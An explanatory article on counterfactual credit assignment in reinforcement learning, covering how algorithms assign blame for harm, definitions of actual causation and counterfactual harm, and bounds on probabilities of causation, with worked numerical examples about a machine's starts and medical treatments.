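# Failure modes of counterfactual credit assignment for learning which actions caused harm

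## What is counterfactual credit assignment, and how does it learn from harm?

Counterfactual credit assignment is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. These methods set the reward or penalty for an action by estimating what would have happened if the program had acted differently. An action should then receive a large penalty if it turned a safe situation into an accident, and no penalty if it did not affect the accident. Standard reinforcement learning does not make this comparison within a single run, so an accident counts against every action the program took before it.

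### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning involves an agent and an environment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent as a program that makes decisions, or actions. Each action changes the state of the environment, and the agent may then receive a number called the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one run from beginning to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

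This scheme represents harm as a negative reward. An engineer might assign −1 to a collision, and the learning algorithm then handles it like any other loss of reward. Most experiments on credit assignment measure lost reward or failed tasks, so we can only infer what they imply about harm. Credit is the number that a learning method gives an action as its share in an outcome, and positive credit makes the action more likely in future. Blame is negative credit for a harmful outcome and does not imply moral guilt. It is spurious when the action neither caused the harm nor made it more likely.

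Much of the theory rests on averages over future episodes. The value of a situation, V(s), is the return that the policy earns on average from situation s onwards. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's average in that situation. V and Q are rarely available, so many systems train a second network, the critic, to predict them from experience.

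Policy gradient methods use credit to improve the policy in small steps. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm shifts the network's parameters so that actions from good episodes become more likely and actions from bad episodes less likely. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, follows this direction:

∇J = E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action taken at step t, and Gₜ is the return from that step onwards. The term ∇ log π is the change in the policy's parameters that makes the action more likely. The bracket in front of it is the credit, which sets the size of the change and reverses its direction when the credit is negative.

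The remaining symbol, b, is the baseline, a number subtracted from the return before the action receives credit. A common choice is the value V(s). Stanford's *Policy Gradients* (2026), a set of course slides, uses a simulated robot that earns reward for forward speed to show why a baseline helps. In one batch the robot falls forwards, stumbles, walks and runs. All four episodes have positive returns, so without a baseline the algorithm makes falling more likely. Subtracting the average return gives the fall negative credit.

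Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves. The baseline's average contribution in situation s is b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s), which equals b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s). This is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the condition for this result, which is that the baseline must not depend on the action taken. A baseline that meets this condition changes only the variance, meaning how far the estimate scatters from one batch to the next. Several counterfactual methods work by putting more information into the baseline, and the condition limits what they can add.

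### Why everything before the harm gets the blame

The credit assignment problem is to work out which actions influenced an outcome, and how much, from a limited number of episodes. Plain policy gradients do little to solve it, because the quantity Gₜ − b(sₜ) includes every reward that came after the action, whatever produced it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes this as crediting by timing and links it to the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

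The consequences are worst when success needs a long chain of correct steps. One wrong action can then spoil the result, and all the correct actions before it receive negative credit too, as Schubert (2022) points out in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, which makes recent actions count for more. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an action that causes harm 50 steps later receives about 8% of the penalty, while a harmless action just before the harm receives nearly the full penalty.

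The same difficulty arises over longer sequences of actions when language models use tools. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment for these models, many of which learn from a single reward at the end of a task. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, runs a task several times and credits every token (a word or piece of a word) in a run with that run's reward minus the group's average reward. A wrong tool call at the third turn therefore receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

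Luck can distort credit assignment even when few steps separate an action from its outcome. Mesnard and colleagues imagine Alice, who plays soccer badly in a new town but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. After the win, a policy gradient update makes Alice's mistakes more likely. An ordinary baseline does not help, because Alice could not know Megan's strength beforehand and had to put the chance of winning at one half. Likewise, when a weak teammate causes a loss, the update makes a careful player's good actions less likely.

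None of this makes the policy gradient wrong on average, as a small example with numbers shows.

### The fast start and the slow start

Suppose a controller starts a machine, choosing a fast start half the time and a slow start the other half. Harm follows a fast start with probability 0.3 and a slow start with probability 0.1. The return is −1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The action-values are −0.3 for the fast start and −0.1 for the slow one, and the average return under the policy is −0.2. With that average as the baseline, any start followed by harm gets credit of −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8, and any other start gets +0.2.

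Averaging over luck gives the right answer:

- fast start: 0.3 × (−0.8) + 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.1
- slow start: 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.2 = +0.1

These are the advantages of the two actions, and in the long run they lead the controller to prefer slow starts. Credit in single episodes can be very different. Seven in ten fast starts end without harm and receive positive credit. A quarter of the harmful episodes began with a slow start, and in each of them this safer action receives credit of −0.8, the same as a fast start would have received.

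The baseline helps a little with this problem. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of a fast start. The expected gradient is −0.05 with or without the baseline, but the baseline reduces the variance of a single-episode estimate from 0.0475 to 0.0375, about a fifth. Without it, harmless episodes would also leave the policy unchanged, because their return of 0 makes the gradient estimate zero. The baseline removes the return expected before the controller chooses, but most of the variance comes from what happens afterward.

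### Same luck, different action

To remove that scatter, a method has to compare the outcome with what would have happened with a different action and the same luck. This differs from asking how often a fast start leads to harm. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with the ladder of causation, whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means observing which things tend to occur together. In the paper's example, a doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. The expensive treatment is associated with bad outcomes even if both work equally well, because the patient's condition affects both the choice of treatment and the result.

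The interventional question, about doing, is what happens on average if someone takes an action regardless of the circumstances that usually prompt it. In the machine example, the controller chooses at random, so we can read the answer directly from the recorded frequencies of 0.3 and 0.1.

Imagining means asking a counterfactual question about an episode that is already over. If the controller started slowly this morning and harm followed, the question is whether harm would also have followed a fast start, everything else being equal. Frequencies alone do not answer this, because the controller cannot start both slowly and fast on the same morning. Balke (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, lists fault diagnosis and the determination of liability among the uses of counterfactuals, and both are close to the question of which action to blame.

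Structural causal models give counterfactual questions definite answers. In such a model, an equation determines each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, call the noise terms scenarios. These terms contain everything about the episode that the agent cannot influence, and once their values are fixed, the model is deterministic. Buesing and colleagues show that any standard reinforcement learning environment can be written as a structural causal model, even if the agent observes only part of it.

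For the machine, let U be a number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh and evenly for each episode, which stands for luck. A low U means bad luck, perhaps a worn valve. One possible model has this equation for harm:

- after a fast start, harm occurs if U is below 0.3
- after a slow start, harm occurs if U is below 0.1

Answering a counterfactual question then takes three steps: to infer the luck from what happened (abduction), to replace the action (intervention), and to rerun the equations with the inferred luck (prediction).

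If a slow start ended in harm, we can infer by abduction that U was below 0.1. A fast start would also have ended in harm, so the slow start made no difference and its blame is zero. If a fast start ended in harm, U was below 0.3. A slow start would have ended in harm only if U was below 0.1, which has a one in three chance. The expected return of a slow start in that same episode is therefore −1/3, and the fast start's credit is −1 − (−1/3), or about −0.67. The table gives both kinds of credit for each type of episode.

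| Start | Outcome | Share of episodes | Return minus the baseline of −0.2 | Return minus the other start's expected return under the same luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Harm | 15% | −0.8 | −0.67 |
| Fast | No harm | 35% | +0.2 | 0 |
| Slow | Harm | 5% | −0.8 | 0 |
| Slow | No harm | 45% | +0.2 | +0.22 |

In the last column, the slow start never receives blame and the fast start never receives praise. Averaged over luck, the credit is −0.2 for a fast start and +0.2 for a slow one, which is the difference between the two action-values. This match follows from a proof by Buesing and colleagues that counterfactual answers, averaged over the episodes that the model generates, equal the interventional answer. With a correct model, counterfactual credit therefore has the same long-run average as ordinary credit and can vary less around it.

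The proof assumes that the model is correct, which cannot be confirmed from the machine's harm rates alone, because other equations produce the same rates of 0.3 and 0.1 but give different answers about this morning. More generally, Mesnard and colleagues note that several structural causal models can fit the same distribution of data. Anyone with the right equations for such a simple machine would also already know that slow starts are safer. The approach is more useful when the rules are easy to model but the circumstances are hard to model. Buesing and colleagues tested their version on a box-pushing puzzle with simple rules of movement and a layout that is mostly hidden from the agent.

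### The main families of method

The methods differ mainly in where they get the missing outcome. Hindsight methods use later events in the episode, such as Megan's evident skill, to judge how much of the result was luck. Model-based counterfactual methods infer the luck in a recorded episode, then use a structural causal model to simulate another action with the same luck. Multi-agent methods compare a team's result with a baseline. Difference rewards use the result expected without one agent's action, while COMA uses a critic's average over that agent's possible actions. Replay methods restore a saved moment, change one action and run the episode from there. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) does this with simulated wildfires.

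Researchers in this field use the word "counterfactual" more loosely than causal theorists do. Mesnard and colleagues note that action-values are interventional quantities, since they average over all the chance events that might follow an action. COMA's critic predicts averages of this kind, so its "counterfactual advantage" is also interventional.

Methods that credit every available action can do more than speed up learning from harm. A plain policy gradient learns about a dangerous action only by taking it and suffering the consequences. Schubert observes that, given enough prior knowledge, methods that credit every action can judge one the agent has never tried, and names robotics and healthcare as places where that would matter. The benefit depends on the prior knowledge being right.

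### Noise, bias and the wrong comparison

Computed credit can be wrong because of noise, bias, or using the wrong comparison, and fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

Noise is error that varies from episode to episode and averages out over many episodes. The −0.8 for an unlucky slow start is noise. Telling the two starts apart takes about 30 episodes of each, if the gap between their average credit must exceed two standard errors. Rarer harm requires many more episodes. If the probabilities were 0.003 and 0.001 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, the same test would need about 4,000 episodes of each start. An algorithm can therefore be correct on average and still assign blame to the wrong action for most of a training run.

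An experiment by Mesnard and colleagues shows how noise can slow learning, though it measures missed reward and not harm. The agent had to pick up a key in one room, could gather apples in the next, and earned a reward of 1 for opening a door at the end. When every apple was worth 1, a standard policy gradient method with a critic solved the task perfectly. When the apples were worth either 1 or 10, at random from one episode to the next, the same method needed around three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, although the value of the apples had nothing to do with the key.

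Bias is error that remains however many episodes the agent runs. Suppose the controller learns from a model of the machine that puts the chance of harm after a slow start at 0.4, when the true figure is 0.1. The average return in the model is −0.35, so the fast start gets a credit of +0.05 and the slow start −0.05. These signs are the reverse of the correct ones, and more simulated episodes only make the wrong estimates more precise. Biased credit can also come from a confounder, which is an unrecorded factor that influences both action and outcome. The patient's condition would be a confounder in the doctor's case if nobody had written it down. A baseline that contains consequences of the action is another source of bias, because it breaks the condition in the proof above.

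Bias in credit is easy to miss when the critic's predictions look good. Moghaddasi stresses that predicting a team's return and assigning credit to individual actions are distinct tasks, since random events can move the return far more than one choice does. With the machine, a critic that predicts −0.2 for both starts is off by only 0.1 for each, a small error when returns jump between 0 and −1. But it gives both starts zero credit, because those errors erase the difference between them that the controller needed to learn.

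Credit is always measured relative to an alternative, called the reference action, and the wrong choice of reference can make credit misleading even when it is free of noise and bias. The slow start's credit is +0.2 relative to a fast start, but −0.1 relative to leaving the machine off, which I assume causes no harm. Both figures are correct, but only the second implies that the slow start deserves blame. Zhang argues that different reference actions define different quantities, and that researchers should stop merging them into one unspecified number called credit.

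For the policy gradient alone, the choice of reference is often harmless. Switching from one fixed reference to another shifts the credit of every action in a situation by the same amount, which acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient. The choice becomes a problem when the reference depends on the action taken, or when someone uses the credit to judge who or what caused the harm. Running more episodes will reveal noise in the credit estimate, and a simulator that can restore past moments may reveal bias. Neither will reveal a wrong comparison, because the estimate is accurate for the comparison being made. Choosing the right comparison requires a view of what makes an action the cause of a harm.

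## When does an action count as the cause of a harm?

Lawyers often use the but-for test to decide whether an action caused a harm. The action counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The counterfactual credit calculated earlier for the machine is a numerical version of this test, so a slow start that ended in harm received no blame.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general causal claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, from claims about a particular event, such as that faulty brakes caused a certain accident. Philosophers call causation in a particular event actual causation. Saying that an action caused a past harm is a claim about actual causation, and for such claims the but-for test can miss real causes and accept false ones.

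### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose an arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes a tree, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. The forest would still have burned if only the match or only the lightning were removed, so neither caused the fire by the but-for test. This problem is called overdetermination. When several learning agents each take an action that is sufficient for the harm, every agent's difference reward can be zero.

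In preemption, one cause produces the harm before a backup cause would have. For example, a fast start might send a surge of pressure through the machine and burst a pipe that a worn valve would have burst a minute later, whichever start the controller had chosen. The surge burst the pipe, but the fast start fails the but-for test because the pipe would have burst anyway. In Halpern's standard example of preemption, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle an instant before Billy's rock would have hit it.

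The test has the opposite problem with omissions, because it counts too many of them as causes of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a story in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have had the clubs, and been better off, if Batman had decided otherwise. Still, it sounds wrong to say that Batman harmed Robin.

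Reinforcement learning does not distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. An action that yields a reward of 0 when 1 was possible lowers the return by as much as an action that yields −1 when 0 was possible, so both get the same credit. Experiments on missed reward can therefore show whether a method finds the action that lowered the return, but not whether that action harmed anyone.

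### Holding some of the facts fixed

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2001 that deals with preemption, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It works inside a structural causal model, with the luck of the episode set to its actual value. An action caused a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the harm both happened.
2. There is an alternative action that would have avoided the harm, provided that certain other facts stay as they actually were. The choice of facts is free, but each must keep its actual value.
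3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause.

If we hold no facts fixed, the second condition is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause of this simple kind is also a cause under the new definition. The two definitions differ on the burst pipe, where the model needs one variable for whether the surge burst the pipe and another for whether the valve did. The valve did not, because the surge burst the pipe first. If we hold that fact fixed and replace the fast start with a slow one, there is no surge, the valve still does not burst the pipe, and the pipe survives, so the fast start was a cause. The worn valve was not a cause, because the pipe would still have burst with a sound valve, whichever actual facts we held fixed.

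In the forest fire example, by contrast, the match alone is not a cause. The fire would depend on the match only if lightning had not struck, but lightning did strike, and the definition lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Changing both the match and the lightning prevents the fire, so the two together are the cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause.

These verdicts depend on which variables the model contains. If the model omits the two variables that record what burst the pipe, the equations for the pipe are the same as those for the forest fire, and the fast start becomes only part of a cause. Halpern also shows that adding variables for how the forest fire came about can turn the match and the lightning from parts of a cause into full causes. A learned model that predicts only whether harm occurs would not contain the facts this definition requires.

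Even a detailed model can give an odd answer. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of survival, even though it only cancelled a threat it had created. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that structural equations are not enough and adds a theory of defaults, which ranks some situations as more normal than others. Halpern admits to knowing no convincing way to prove any definition of causation right, and settles for showing that one is useful.

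### Harm compared with a reference action

Identifying harms takes more than a definition of causation. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it.

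To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what a reference action, which they call the default action, would have produced under the same luck:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

In this formula, a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The utility U measures how good the result is for the person affected. The reference action is ā, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have led to. The sum runs over the possible values y\* of that outcome, and the first factor in the sum relies on the abduction step described earlier. The max keeps only the cases in which the person would have done better under the reference action. A matching formula for benefit keeps the cases in which the person would have done worse.

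In the model of the two treatments, three independent traits determine whether a patient survives. Half of patients would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are fatally allergic to treatment 2. The reference action is giving no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Treatment 1 then has an expected harm of 0, because nobody who dies after it would have lived untreated. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2.

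In both cases benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is also the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's advantage in expected utility over the reference action always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. Counterfactual credit assignment, when it works correctly, has the same long-run average as ordinary credit, so an agent rewarded for survival would still learn to be indifferent between the two treatments.

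### Putting harm into the objective

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from its utility, where h is the harm and λ sets how much it matters. They show how this differs from penalising variance with an example in which an AI assistant manages Alice's uncertain investment. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough, because it counts ordinary market swings against its own actions. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone makes the trade if λ is high enough, because the extra $10 leaves Alice better off whatever the market does.

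Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar penalty to reinforcement learning. They subtract a multiple of the harm rate, the probability that the chosen action turns out worse for an individual than the reference action. In their opening example, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication at two points. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the surgeries leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and cuts the harm rate to a quarter.

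Richens and colleagues also prove that, without such a penalty, agents are not protected in general against choosing harmful actions. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. If an agent maximises the user's expected utility, and that utility depends on the outcome and not just on the action chosen, there is always some change in how outcomes follow from actions that puts a strictly harmful policy among the agent's best policies, even if the agent is retrained in the changed environment.

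Another theorem extends this to every objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, including discounted reward, provided there are at least two actions besides the reference. The proof uses environments in which each action has the same outcome probabilities but causes different amounts of harm. An agent with such an objective cannot tell these environments apart, so it must choose wrongly in at least one.

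These theorems are narrow in scope. Both proofs construct environments in which the competing actions have the same expected utility, and they count an objective as harmful if even one of its best policies is harmful. A utility maximiser could break the tie in favour of the harmless action. The proofs also show only that a bad change exists, not how likely it is. Their underlying point still applies to credit assignment, because outcome frequencies do not determine harm, and a learner that sees only rewards may therefore have no information that distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones.

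Richens and colleagues estimated the size of the effect for drug doses, using a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the reference action was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Harm rises steeply near the dose with the greatest average improvement, so giving up 0.2% of that improvement halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% removes 90% of it. Harm here means only that symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug, so side effects do not count. The figures also depend on the model's estimate of how each treated patient would have fared untreated, which no trial can measure directly.

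### Omission and preemption under this definition

The choice of reference action determines whether an omission counts as a harm. If Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that Bob would have liked, the natural reference is giving him nothing, so the harm is zero. But if Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural reference is handing them over, so keeping them is a harm.

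The basic formula needs an addition to handle preemption. Suppose Alice robs Bob of the clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob loses them either way, so the basic formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues therefore define a path-specific harm, which includes an action's effects along some causal routes and blocks others. If we block the route through Eve's behaviour, Eve stays inactive in the imagined alternative where Alice doesn't rob Bob. Bob keeps the clubs in that alternative, so Alice's robbery counts as harming him.

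The causal model does not determine which routes to block, so the modeller has to choose. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two stories with identical equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots Bob to spare him the pain. They block the route through Eve in the theft, so Alice counts as harming Bob, but leave it open in the shooting, so she does not. Both verdicts seem reasonable, but they depend on a judgement about which question matters in each story. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result.

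### Harm as falling below a default utility

Instead of a reference action, Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, the level of well-being that a person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than this default and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. They use the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, so preemption needs no separate treatment. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because the default is having no clubs. If Robin were a caddy who had received new clubs from Batman every season, the default would be higher and keeping the clubs would harm him. Similarly, withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

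The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) turns this into a number. For each alternative that would have led to a better outcome, it takes the lower of that outcome's utility and the default utility, then subtracts the utility of what happened. The harm is the largest of these differences.

Richens and colleagues conclude that treatment 1 never harms anyone. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% figure is 0.2 × 0.8, because one patient in five dies after treatment 1 and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those who die. Another 4% of patients die after treatment 1 but would have died whatever the doctor did. Every death after treatment 2 counts as a harm because the treatment killed the patient before the disease could.

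Richens and colleagues reply that medicine does not use the word "harm" this way. If treatment 1 fails a patient whom treatment 2 would have cured, people call it less effective for that patient, not harmful. The comparison also holds the doctor to the best choice for each individual, which may depend on traits that nobody could observe. To support their case, they describe a soldier drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank and two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier only if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second only if the officer does not. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, we can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as causing the death and harming the soldier, although the soldier would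 have died either way. Halpern's notion of normality might rule out this verdict, since it is abnormal for the first sharpshooter to hold fire during a rescue, but the definition of harm includes no such condition.

Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the reference because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that the reference action is harmless only in comparison with itself, which is trivially true and implies no moral approval. That is a fair answer for describing a past event, when one can pick a suitable comparison. It is less reassuring for training, where the penalty λh is always zero for the reference action. In the treatment example, an agent with λ above 3 would rather leave patients untreated, with half of them dying, than give treatment 2, because 0.8 − 0.1λ is then less than 0.5.

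### How the reference action changes the verdict

The same model of the treatments shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose a patient has died, and we want to know the probability that the patient would have lived had the doctor acted differently. The table compares what the doctor did with doing nothing, with the usual practice (assumed here to be treatment 1), and with the best alternative for that patient.

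| What the doctor did | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with usual practice | Compared with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Leaving the patient untreated causes no harm by the first standard but almost certainly causes death by the last. Richens and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on the question. Doing nothing is the natural reference for a bystander with no duty of care, so one who walks past the patient has failed to help but has not caused harm. A doctor who neglects a treatment that the guidelines require has caused harm relative to that treatment. But usual practice is a poor reference for judging whether the usual treatment is itself dangerous, since any action has zero harm relative to itself.

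Whether an action counts as the cause of a harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring Bob, the driver. A collision would have been worse. If those are the only two options, the manufacturer can argue that the car did the best it could. Bob argues that the car could instead have sounded an alert and let him swerve. If he could have avoided the crash that way, steering into the fence was worse than an available alternative, and the manufacturer's argument fails.

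Learning algorithms build in a choice of this kind even if nobody states it. The advantage compares an action with the policy's average, so its reference is the policy's usual behaviour. In the machine example, a fast start always has a 0.3 risk of harm, but its advantage is −0.18 if the controller makes fast starts 10% of the time, −0.1 at 50% and −0.02 at 90%. The dangerous action therefore receives less blame as it becomes more common. Learning still moves in the right direction because the slow start's advantage grows as the fast start's blame shrinks. But reading the advantage as a measure of responsibility would wrongly imply that each fast start does less harm when the controller makes them more often.

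### The better policy and the cause of this event

In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) separate the question of whether something can cause a harm from the easily confused question of whether it did so in a particular case. Their example is a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court left the first claim open only for the highest dose, and held that the women in the two test cases could not establish the second.

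Someone deciding whether to take Lipitor needs two probabilities, the risk of diabetes with the drug and the risk without it. Good trials can supply both, and Dawid and Musio argue that this decision does not require counterfactuals. They argue that counterfactuals are needed after a patient has taken the drug and developed diabetes, when both events are known but the connection between them is still uncertain.

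Finding a better policy is a task of the first sort if "better" means a higher average return, but not everyone accepts that condition. Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in precision medicine between Dawid and Senn, who would treat a patient whenever the average effect is positive, and Mueller and Pearl, who would give extra weight to the probability of harm. Treatment 2's average effect of 0.3 is enough to apply Dawid and Senn's rule. Applying Mueller and Pearl's rule requires separate figures for the benefit of 0.4 and the harm of 0.1, which average effects do not provide.

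Average effects are not enough to attribute a harm to an action. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) counts a variable as a cause for a given person if some change in it would have changed that person's outcome, whatever it does to other people. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) draws a related distinction between two measures for a single step in an agent's run. Both change the action at that step and let the agent decide the later steps again. One redraws the randomness in the later steps and averages over it, while the other keeps the randomness from the actual run. The paper argues that, in its setting, the two measures are different quantities, not just noisier and steadier estimates of the same one.

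A method can therefore find the better policy and still misidentify the cause of a particular harm. The ordinary policy gradient does this whenever it assigns blame to an unlucky slow start. Counterfactual credit corrects that error, but it also assigns zero credit to the fast start that burst the pipe, because the worn valve would have burst it a minute later. Zero is the right credit for choosing future starts, since a slow start would not have saved the pipe that day, but it is the wrong answer for an investigator who wants to know what burst the pipe.

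## Can data show what would have happened otherwise?

The counterfactual credit calculated earlier for the machine relied on an equation in which a single number, U, determined the results of both a fast and a slow start. Other equations fit the same harm rates, 0.3 after a fast start and 0.1 after a slow one, but give different counterfactual credit. More data cannot show which equation is right, because each episode shows the outcome of only one action. Engineers can rerun an episode with the same random numbers only in a simulator, as a later section describes.

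### What the harm rates leave open

Suppose the luck of each morning determines what either start would lead to. On some mornings both starts would end in harm, on some only one of them would, and on the rest neither would. Let q be the share of mornings on which both would. The harm rates then determine the other shares:

| | Slow start would end in harm | Slow start would be safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
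| Fast start would end in harm | q | 0.3 − q | 0.3 |
| Fast start would be safe | 0.1 − q | 0.6 + q | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Unlimited randomised starts would measure the totals exactly but not q, because nobody sees both outcomes on the same morning. The only limit on q is that no share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.1.

Blame for a particular harm depends on q. If a fast start ends in harm, the probability that a slow start would have avoided it is (0.3 − q)/0.3, which lies between 2/3 and 1. If a slow start ends in harm, the probability that a fast start would have avoided it is (0.1 − q)/0.1, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The same data are therefore consistent with choosing the slow start causing none of the harms that follow it, or all of them.

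Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general result. They define the probability of necessity, PN, as the probability that the harm would not have happened without the action, given that both happened. Let p be the harm rate after the action taken and p′ the harm rate after the alternative. If no hidden factor influences both action and outcome, then

max(0, p − p′)/p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − p′)/p

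These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk, and the lower bound explains this rule of thumb, because PN must then exceed one half. The fast start triples the risk, so it passes this test. For the slow start, which lowers the risk, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is one.

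The counterfactual is much less uncertain for episodes without harm. After a safe slow start, the probability that a fast start would have caused harm is (0.3 − q)/0.9, which lies between 0.22 and 0.33. If the harm rates were 0.003 and 0.001, this range would shrink to between 0.002 and 0.003, while the ranges for the two harmful cases would stay at 2/3 to 1 and 0 to 1. When harm is rare, data therefore determine the credit for safe episodes almost exactly, but the blame for harmful ones remains as uncertain as before.

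### Narrowing the range with other records

Measurements taken before the action can narrow the bounds, as *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes. Suppose a sensor shows that the valve is worn on a fifth of mornings. On those mornings, harm follows 90% of fast starts and 50% of slow ones. On other mornings, it follows 15% of fast starts and no slow ones. The overall rates of harm are still 0.3 for fast starts and 0.1 for slow ones.

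On mornings with a worn valve, the two harm rates sum to 140%, so both starts must end in harm on at least 40% of those mornings. This puts q between 0.08 and 0.1. When a slow start has ended in harm, the probability that a fast start would have avoided it is now at most 0.2, whereas before it could have been 1. *Causes of Effects* (2021) shows that combining measured variables with a known causal diagram can tighten the bounds further.

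If the records covered everything that affects the outcome, the range would narrow to a single value. The box-pushing puzzle of Buesing and colleagues comes close to this. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that each move in the puzzle has only one possible result once the layout is known. The layout is then the only unknown to infer, so no further assumption about chance is needed.

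Data on people's own choices can also provide information that a randomised trial lacks. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 1.6% of patients given the drug died, compared with 1.4% of those not given it. The trial alone puts no limits on PN for this patient, because the bounds above assume that no hidden factor influenced both the choice of the drug and the outcome. Half of the patients who chose for themselves took the drug. Of these, 0.2% died, compared with 2.8% of those who declined it.

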